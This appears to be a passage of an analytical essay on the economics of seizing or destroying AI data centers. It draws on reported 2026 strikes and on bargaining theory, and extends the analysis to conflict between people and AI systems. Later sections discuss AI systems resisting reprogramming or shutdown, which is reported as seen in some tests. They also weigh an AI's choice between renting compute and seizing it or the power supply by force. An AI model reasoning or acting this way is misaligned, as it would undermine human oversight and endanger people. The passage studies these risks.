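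If the sources are right, Iran altered one of the world's largest AI projects without hitting it, though the Emirates have not announced any such change. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned and the details were under continuous review. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, will probably stay where it is, with extra protection. Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost.

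### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in mid-September, and Ukraine struck back in October. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists five Russian sites. The Ukrainian sites in the table below come from Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), and the details of the damage to the Yandex sites come from Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

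| Date | Site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged, but services ran from backup sites |
| September 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down; several television channels went off the air |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Operations stopped |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several sections knocked out |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Operations stopped |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Owner disclosed little |
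| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Owner disclosed little |

Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, often called Russia's Google, disrupted banking, shopping, taxis and court hearings. The company had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days. The sites struck in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November 11, most services were running again, but full repairs could take up to six months.

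Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The rest, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, is permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup service lost no data. Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

Ukraine had kept critical data on servers in allied countries, which limited the harm from Russia's attacks. Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia. Since October, some Russian companies have looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, an article from UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs.

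### Whether Yandex lost its supercomputers

The damage to Russia's AI capacity is harder to establish. The three Yandex sites housed the company's supercomputers, including Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed one. These supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, which Russia cannot easily replace.

Four computing specialists thought Yandex's servers had suffered serious damage, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, so fans may have drawn in soot from the fires. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board that the flames never reached. The specialists expected cleaning to take months and replacing the chips years.

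Yandex denied this on October 26, saying that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). Neither account is conclusive. The specialists inferred damage from the fires and the cooling system, and Yandex had an interest in reassuring its customers and investors.

Even by Yandex's own account, Ukrainian strikes had put its supercomputers out of use for at least two weeks, and they were still offline when the company made its statement (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026).

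The strikes probably made little difference to the global AI competition. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The supercomputers were also small by American standards. They had fewer than 4,000 A100s in total, according to Yandex's published specifications. At $1.50 an hour each, those chips would rent for about $50 million a year, which is far too little to justify invading Russia.

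### Why destruction can beat capture

Destroying a data center earns the attacker nothing, so it cannot pay in Liberman's sense. But it can still improve the attacker's relative position by weakening a rival.

Suppose two rivals have 100 units of compute each. One captures 40 of the other's units, and half of them still work. The attacker now has 120 units to its rival's 60, a ratio of 2 to 1. If it had destroyed the 40 units instead, it would have 100 to its rival's 60, or 1.67 to 1. Destruction achieves two-thirds of the increase in the ratio and takes far less effort than an occupation. Capture leaves the attacker with 20 more units, but destruction is the better choice if capture takes extra resources worth at least that much.

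How much of the gain destruction brings depends on how much compute each side had before. Let A be the attacker's compute, B the rival's, k the amount it attacks and w the share of captured equipment that works. Capture changes the ratio from A/B to (A + wk)/(B − k), and destruction changes it to A/(B − k). Subtracting A/B from each and dividing the second gain by the first gives

*Share of the gain that destruction brings = A/(A + wB)*

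The amount attacked, k, cancels out. With half the captured equipment working, the results are:

| Attacker and rival at the start | After capturing 40 | After destroying 40 | Share of the gain that destruction brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 220 to 60 | 200 to 60 | 80 percent |
| 100 and 100 | 120 to 60 | 100 to 60 | 67 percent |
| 20 and 100 | 40 to 60 | 20 to 60 | 29 percent |

Destroying a rival's chips is a good substitute for capturing them when the attacker already has plenty of compute. A state with very little gains much more by capturing them, if it can. With 1 unit of compute against a rival's 100, it would gain only about 2 percent as much from destroying chips as from capturing the same chips. Iran's attacks therefore make little sense as an attempt to catch up in compute. Iran had other reasons to strike, such as punishing the Gulf states for hosting American forces.

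Drones are also cheap compared with what they can destroy. Fire Point, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said its FP-1 drones had disabled sections of the Kaluga site, which was designed for 63 megawatts (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). Press reports price an FP-1 at around $55,000, so a hundred would cost about $5.5 million. Building 63 megawatts of new AI capacity would cost about $3 billion at the builders' estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. Much of the equipment at Kaluga was probably older and cheaper than new AI hardware, and most of it survived, but the attacker still has a large cost advantage.

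Data centers are also easy to hit because they are large, and a small explosion can disable their power or cooling equipment. Russia does not have enough air defenses to cover all its territory.

### Retaliation, rebuilding and shared customers

The rival can retaliate in kind. If each side destroys 40 of the other's 100 units, the ratio between them is unchanged, but both have fallen behind any third country that still has 100. Something like this happened between Russia and Ukraine in the autumn. After the first strikes on Yandex, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion", without claiming responsibility for them (Kanchwala, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). A state with few data centers has less to fear from such retaliation, though its enemy can choose other targets.

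Rebuilding also erases the gain from destruction. Once the rival has replaced its 40 units, an attacker that destroyed them is level again at 100 to 100, while one that captured them still leads 120 to 100 until the captured chips become obsolete. How long the gain from destruction lasts depends on whether the rival can buy chips. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on new infrastructure, so a few damaged sites in the Gulf hardly reduce its total capacity. Yandex, however, might need years to replace its A100s. Destruction therefore works best against a rival under embargo, but such a rival probably has less compute to begin with.

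Many data centers also serve customers in several countries. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* describes how the attacks on Yandex disrupted daily life in other countries where it operates. Iran's attacks hurt businesses in the Emirates and Bahrain that rented servers from Amazon. An attacker could even shut down services that its own companies use. Ukraine faced little of this risk when it attacked Yandex, but a Chinese attack on a data center in Malaysia might cut off Chinese companies that rent chips there.

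### Could any of these attackers have captured the sites?

None of the attackers could occupy what it hit. Iran had no realistic way to land an army in the Emirates and hold Amazon's data centers. The Yandex sites are hundreds of kilometers from the front, and Russian troops have not been near Kyiv since the spring of 2022. The three states destroyed data centers because they could not reach them on the ground, which is the main reason this record is weak evidence of what a state would do if it could choose between destruction and capture.

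The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is a better test of the choice between capturing and destroying, because Russian troops could reach it. Russia has kept the plant despite getting no electricity from it, so it evidently thought the plant was worth having, or at least worth keeping from Ukraine. An army that found an intact data center in its path might also keep it.

Russia's Defense Ministry said that Ukrainian data centers processed intelligence for the armed forces, and Ukraine called its own strikes a response to Russia's. These are ordinary wartime reasons for bombing infrastructure, and neither side described its aims in terms of AI. Both had already attacked each other's energy supplies.

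A captured data center is as easy to hit as any other, and its former owner knows where it is. If Russia seized a data center near the front, Ukraine could send drones against it the next day. The captor would have to pay for air defenses or move the chips out of range. Yandex removed its supercomputers from damaged sites in less than three weeks, so moving a few thousand chips is practical, but moving 100,000 under fire would be much harder. Fires can also ruin the equipment before the captor arrives. If the specialists were right about the soot, fires from fighting near a site could damage far more equipment than the explosions.

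### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

Some strategists want states to use the vulnerability of data centers to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

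Hendrycks and his colleagues reason that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence would fear that the rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, which could be a disaster for all countries. Either fear gives the state a reason to stop the project. The state could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling equipment and finally to strikes on the data centers. If every state expects this response, none should try to race ahead alone. The researchers call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. To make it more stable, they recommend that states clarify how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and find ways to verify what rivals are doing.

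The events of 2026 support the physical part of this argument. Fairly cheap drones can stop a large data center, and a company that expects to lose one site may be unprepared to lose three. The events give less support to the idea that threatening data centers would deter anyone. The Emirates responded to Iran's threat by planning to spread out and protect their data centers, and continued the project. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers provoked Ukraine into attacking Russian ones. These are imperfect tests, because Hendrycks and his colleagues mean a threat to attack only if a rival uses AI to seek dominance. Iran's threat was part of a war, and the Emirates could not have removed it by building a less ambitious AI system.

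All of the 2026 attacks also took place in wars already under way. Bombing a data center in the United States or China would start a war with a nuclear power, so a threat to do it is much less believable than a threat of covert sabotage. A saboteur would also have to time the attack well. An attack that came too early might only delay the rival while it rebuilt somewhere safer. An attack after training would leave the rival short of compute to run its finished model, but would not destroy the model if the rival had a copy abroad.

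### Prevention is a different motive from profit

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project is trying to avoid a loss, so the market value of the hardware does not limit what it might spend on the attack. Suppose its leaders see a 10 percent chance that their country will eventually lose 1,000 units because of the project, an expected loss of 100 units. If destroying the data center would eliminate that danger, they could rationally spend up to 100 units on an attack, even if the chips inside were worth only 40. If the attack would only delay the danger by a year, it would be worth much less.

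As in Copeland's account of Japan in 1941, the leaders attack because they expect peace to be worse. But Japan needed to keep the oil fields working, whereas Israel wanted only to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The attack may even have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Iraq to begin a more determined program in secret. A large data center is hard to hide, but a government could respond to sabotage by giving its AI laboratories more money and better security.

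The figures that make conquest look unprofitable are little reassurance about preventive attacks, because a government that only wants to stop a rival's project doesn't need the chips to work afterward.

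## Whether automation would make conquest pay again, for states and for AI systems

The calculations so far describe economies in which people do most of the work. If AI systems did most of the work, a conqueror might take the machines and the land and have little use for the people. AI systems with their own goals could also take part in these conflicts. They would need compute to pursue those goals and, like states, would have to rent, buy or take it.

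### The argument that automation would bring conquest back

The forum post *AGI & War* makes the argument in a few paragraphs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do. The post responds to the economist Garett Jones, who had suggested that very powerful AI might leave people alone, since powerful countries already live beside weak ones without destroying them. The author thinks AGI would remove the reason for that restraint:

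1. Most of what an economy earns today goes to people for their work. A smaller part goes to the owners of land, minerals and machines.
2. People are hard to steal, because they are hard to control and a war destroys much of what they produce. Trade is a better way to benefit from their work.
3. AGI would do the same work for little more than its running costs, and competition would push human wages down to that level.
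4. People would then live on income from property, which is easier to take than labor.
5. A conqueror could therefore seize most of what it used to trade for.

The author's example is the United States, which could probably defeat Mexico today but would struggle to occupy it and would lose an important trading partner. The author argues that after AGI, the United States could kill Mexico's whole population, replace the workers with copies of its own AI systems, and keep the natural resources. Trade would hardly suffer, because the new workforce would produce about as much as the old one.

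Some invented numbers show how much the change could matter. Suppose a conqueror can keep 20 percent of wages and 80 percent of property income:

*Extraction = 0.2 × wages + 0.8 × property income*

| | People do most of the work | Machines do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Property income | 40 | 90 |
| Taken from wages | 12 | 2 |
| Taken from property | 32 | 72 |
| Total extraction | 44 | 74 |

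The increase is larger when coercion works badly. Germany took more than half of French GDP in 1943, which it could hardly have done without taking a good part of what French workers earned. If the conqueror could keep 50 percent of wages, it would get 62 before automation and 77 after, so automation would add 15 instead of 30. Anyone who accepts Liberman's view that coercion works well should therefore expect automation to add less to the gains from conquest.

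### Earlier wars for property without people

The post contains no data, but some historical evidence fits the premise that conquerors prefer land to people. After its war with Mexico from 1846 to 1848, the United States kept about half of Mexico's territory but only a tiny share of its people, leaving Mexico the populous center and south. However, racial prejudice also turned many Americans against annexing the rest.

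Oil states are the closest modern equivalent of an automated economy, since a few workers can extract most of the wealth. That wealth tempts invaders, but it has seldom been enough on its own to bring about conquest. Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, which fits the argument, but several other small Gulf states have gone unconquered for half a century despite being just as rich and nearly as weak. American protection explains much of this. Coe and Markowitz would add that the countries best able to take the oil are too productive to gain from doing so.

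### Whether the property would keep its value

Wages might not fall as far as the post assumes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that most economists think machines and workers complement each other, and that labor's share of income has not collapsed as machines have spread. When technology makes some goods cheap, people can also spend a larger share of their income on goods and services that still need human work, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. But earlier machines could do only some jobs, so this record is weak evidence about how AI that could do nearly all of them would affect wages.

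Machines also wear out or become obsolete. Suppose that 30 of the 90 units of property income come from land and minerals, and 60 from chips and other machines whose income falls by 30 percent a year. A conqueror that replaced none of the machines would take 74 units in the first year, 60 in the second, 50 in the third and 42 in the fourth, which is less than the 44 units that the old economy yielded at the start.

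A conqueror with automated factories could replace the machines it seized, but it could also have made those machines at home instead of seizing them. It could not make more land, copper or sites for power stations. *AGI & War* names natural resources as the prize and predicts that the sea floor will become prime real estate because of its ores, geothermal energy and cooling water. Automation therefore gives a conqueror a better reason to seize a mine than a data center. Data centers would be worth seizing mainly for a state that had cheap AI labor but could not make or buy enough chips.

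Automation would remove one obstacle to running a captured data center, since the captor's own AI systems and robots could replace technicians who refused to work. The site would still need electricity, and its former owner could still bomb it.

### What a war between automated armies would cost

Defenders would automate too. A small country that cannot raise a large army could build or buy machines to fight for it, and cheap drones have already disabled a data center. In the table above, automation adds 30 units a year to what the conqueror takes. If automated resistance also raised the yearly cost of holding the territory by 30, automation would leave the conqueror no better off. Automated police could lower that cost instead. Nobody has yet fought a war or run an occupation with a mostly automated force, so either outcome is possible.

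Opportunity cost could also go either way. In the earlier example based on Coe and Markowitz's theory, a rich state lost money by sending 100,000 people to seize an oil field. Suppose it could send 100,000 machines instead:

| | People | Machines, when compute is plentiful | Machines, when compute is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each would otherwise produce in a year | $100,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 |
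| Forgone production per year | $10 billion | $2 billion | $15 billion |
| Income from the oil per year | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Result | Loses $4 billion | Gains $4 billion | Loses $9 billion |

The post assumes the middle column, because in its scenario AGI has pushed the price of labor down to the cost of running the AI. If that happened, high productivity would no longer restrain rich countries from conquest. If compute stayed scarce, every machine in the army would use chips that could earn more elsewhere. Compute would then be expensive to fight with, but also more valuable to capture.

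Another forum post, *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), applies similar reasoning to a state's own citizens. It argues that states now need their people for military strength and trade, and that most of the economy exists to supply those people. Once machines do the work, a state that killed its population could put the resources that had supplied them into weapons and exports. Rivals would have to do the same or be overrun, so most of humanity would die even if no AI turned against its makers.

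The conclusion follows only if governments want power above everything else, but most spend heavily on people who add nothing to military strength, such as pensioners. One respondent to the post doubts that states would kill their own citizens, if only because of inertia, but expects competition to leave less and less for human welfare. The respondent also notes that nuclear weapons would still let a poorer country retaliate against a richer one with more drones. On that reasoning, automation would mainly endanger countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector.

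### Why a profitable conquest need not lead to war

A threatened country could also pay to be left alone. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a state's expected gain from fighting is not enough to explain a war. War destroys things that both sides want, so they could always do better by agreeing beforehand to terms that reflect the likely result.

James Fearon, a political scientist, gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In general, if side A wins with probability p, and the war costs A and B the shares a and b of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever

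*p − a < A's share < p + b*

This assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the sides can divide what is in dispute. Compute is easy to divide, since one side can transfer it chip by chip or rent it out by the hour. A country facing a stronger, automated neighbor could hand over some of its minerals or computing time and keep the rest, much as Vichy France paid Germany, but without being invaded first.

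Automation could leave less room for error, though. Suppose it raised the stakes from $100 to $400 while war still cost each side $20. Each side would then expect $180 from fighting, and both would prefer peace only if A received between 45 and 55 percent of the total, compared with 30 to 70 percent before. A smaller disagreement about who would win could rule out every deal, because a split that both sides preferred to war would exist only if their estimates of their own chances added up to less than 110 percent, down from 140 percent when the stakes were $100.

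### How bargaining breaks down

Fearon thinks rational states fight mainly for two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

Japan's war with Russia in 1904 is Fearon's example of private information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia would have dismissed mere claims of strength, and revealing the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

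Commitment is hardest when one side is growing stronger. Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. The declining side has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 percent chance next year. Each side loses 10 units if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on.

- If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
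- If it waits, the most it can get this year is 100. Next year it could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so its rival need offer it hardly more than that. Waiting is worth about 110.

The declining side attacks, even if its rival offers it everything this year. Both sides would prefer a deal to war if it gave the declining side 140 units over the two years and left its rival 60, since the rival expects only 50 from war. But the rival cannot promise to hand over another 40 next year, when it will be strong enough to refuse. If the declining side's chance of winning now were only 50 percent, it would expect 90 from war and keep the peace.

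A similar problem arises when the prize is a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. AI chips could be such a prize, because a state that receives them can build better weapons and bargain harder the next time. But Fearon adds that this causes war only if even the smallest possible concession would sharply change the odds of victory, and a few thousand chips would rarely do that.

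### When one of the parties is an AI system

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human abilities and different goals. He accepts that both sides would gain from a deal but thinks the usual obstacles to one would be especially large.

People and AI systems might disagree badly about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, and scores on AI tests do not translate into a chance of winning one. Biological weapons would not affect software, and researchers do not fully understand how AI systems reach their decisions. People might also be overconfident because they think of AI as a tool and see no need to bargain with it.

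Humanity would also be like the declining side in the example. AI systems have so far improved at predictable rates with more data and computing power, though some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI systems also increasingly help to improve AI. Goldstein argues that people could not trust an AI system to keep today's bargain once it became much stronger. The AI system might expect people to strike first for that reason, which would give it a motive to strike even earlier.

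Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation between people and AI systems would change the balance of power. An AI system would gain strength for the next dispute if people let it improve itself, and lose strength if it accepted an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either. Compute might be easier to bargain over because people could supply it in small amounts, unless a small increase produced a sudden jump in ability.

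A war might also be hard to limit once it had begun. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often respect boundaries that both can recognize without discussion, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no territory or civilians, and the data centers they ran on might be in human cities. Goldstein suggests creating such limits by publishing a "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that would put a particular computing cluster at stake for each human city. Goldstein also suggests measuring AI abilities better, slowing their growth, giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, and trading with them.

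Researchers have measured how AI improves with data and computing power, and historians have documented wars that began because one side feared the other's growth. But the claim that AI systems would behave like rival states still rests only on analogy.

### The proposal to give AI systems rights

Goldstein developed the suggestion about trade with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. They begin with the position of an AI system under current law, which treats the system as its owner's property. If its goals differ even partly from the owner's, the owner has good reason to reprogram or replace it, and the system would have good reason to resist if it could. In some tests, existing models have already resisted attempts to change their goals.

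They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI system:

| | AI system attacks | AI system holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People hold back | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

A promise not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, though they are not human. An AI system could then trade something people want, such as a vaccine, for computing time to use as it liked.

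Each small exchange in their model is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. The exchanges can continue after that, but a side can take everything by surprise attack only once.

The calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but that holds only if the discount rate is low. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/r today, where r is the discount rate per exchange, so it exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if r is below 0.06 percent. At 5 percent a year, daily exchanges are worth about 22,000, but weekly exchanges are worth only about 3,200, so attacking would yield more no matter how long the trade went on. The payoffs are invented, but the problem is general, because a party in a hurry may prefer to take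 what it wants now.

Even with trade, both sides could still attack, because each would rather attack than wait for an attack it expects. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself show that people intended to cooperate.

They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have had less religious conflict since. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review they cite found that about twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite. All of this evidence comes from groups that could not copy themselves or do without each other's labor.

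### What renting compute requires

Renting compute would be the peaceful alternative to seizing it, for an AI system as for a state. But a company that rents a cluster relies on legal protections that an AI system lacks.

| What the renter needs | Position of an AI system that is someone's property | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The owner is entitled to whatever it earns | It can pay only if the owner agrees |
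| Lawful title | It owns neither the computing time nor the results | Others can take what it has paid for |
| An enforceable contract | It cannot sue | The landlord can keep the payment and deliver nothing |
| Protection from shutdown | The owner may delete it, and the landlord controls the machines | It may not exist long enough to benefit |

An AI agent can order computing time through its user's account, but it then has to rely on the user's goodwill, because the user is the customer and can cancel the order or keep the results.

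People whose own property is safe may still avoid trading with someone whose property could be confiscated. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Anyone who had lent to an imprisoned merchant lost the money, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese at all. A company that sold compute to an AI system would run a similar risk if the system's owner could later claim the payment.

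The lack of an enforceable contract matters least if an AI system rents chips by the hour, because an owner who cheats then gains one hour's rent and loses a customer. But a long training run may need thousands of chips for months, and an owner who stopped it halfway could do much more damage.

Shutdown is the hardest problem because damages, which can compensate a company for lost servers, are no use to an AI system that no longer exists. A trustee could sue on the system's behalf, but that would help it only if someone could restore it afterward. People also have good reason to keep the power to switch off an AI system they do not trust, even though that power makes renting less dependable for the system. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems sue over deliberate or reckless destruction, but they also want the systems to have strict duties, such as reporting how they use their compute.

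An AI system gains from renting compute only if all four conditions hold. Suppose renting would then be worth 100 to the system after rent, and trying to take the compute by force would be worth 40. If each condition independently had a 95 percent chance of holding, renting would have an expected value of 0.95⁴ × 100, or about 81. At 70 percent each, the expected value would be about 24, and force would be the better choice. The same reasoning applies to a state that expects its suppliers to cut it off, except that a state has its own courts and bank accounts and nobody can delete it.

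Rights could also make an AI system more dangerous by letting it earn enough to become much stronger. Salib and Goldstein think this would increase the overall risk only if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become so strong that it had nothing to fear from war or gain from trade. They would forbid it to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight. Their argument that rights would do more good than harm assumes that, without them, such a system would attack almost at once. If people could control it without granting it rights, the case for taking this risk is much weaker.

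### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee peace

The proposal works only as long as people have something to sell. According to the theory of comparative advantage, they might still have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour but charge $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

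The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid work in the same way. If computing power is scarce, an AI system that uses chips for something a person could do gives up other valuable work those chips could have done. It might therefore pay people to maintain its servers even if its own robots would do the job better. Salib and Goldstein point out that the advantage of hiring people need not disappear as AI improves, because the AI's computing time becomes more valuable too.

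But the theory compares trade with no trade, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger party simply takes what it wants. Suppose people own a power station that earns them 10 units a year, and an AI system could use the electricity to produce 1,000. If it buys the electricity for 50, both sides gain, and the AI system keeps 950. If it could seize the station at a cost equivalent to 20 a year, it would keep 980. More generally, a stronger party with no scruples prefers trade only if

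*cost of seizure + value of the weaker party's future work > price of trade*

In this example, people could lower their price to just under 20, and both sides would still be better off than if they fought, as Fearon's theory predicts. But comparative advantage does not ensure that people will earn enough to buy food. If they needed 30 units a year to live and their work was worth nothing to the AI system, no price would both keep them alive and give the AI system a reason to pay instead of seizing the station.

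Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger. People do not need AI chips to survive, so they can work for an AI system that is short of chips without using up its supply. But they do need energy, so an AI system that was short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI system might solve the shortage by building fusion reactors, but until the reactors were ready, it would still have to decide whether to take everyone else's electricity.

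They also briefly mention that people could prepare to destroy resources an AI system would want if it tried to take over, which would make seizing them less worthwhile. Like the proposal to wreck Taiwan's chip factories, this has the weakness that people would be destroying things they also needed.

The Cherokee are an example of what can happen when a stronger neighbor wants a people's land. In the early nineteenth century they farmed, traded with American settlers and had treaties with the United States that recognized their territory. But Georgia wanted the land for cotton, and then prospectors found gold there. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling. The federal government drove the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died. They had treaties, a court ruling and goods to sell, but they could not make seizing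 the land unprofitable.
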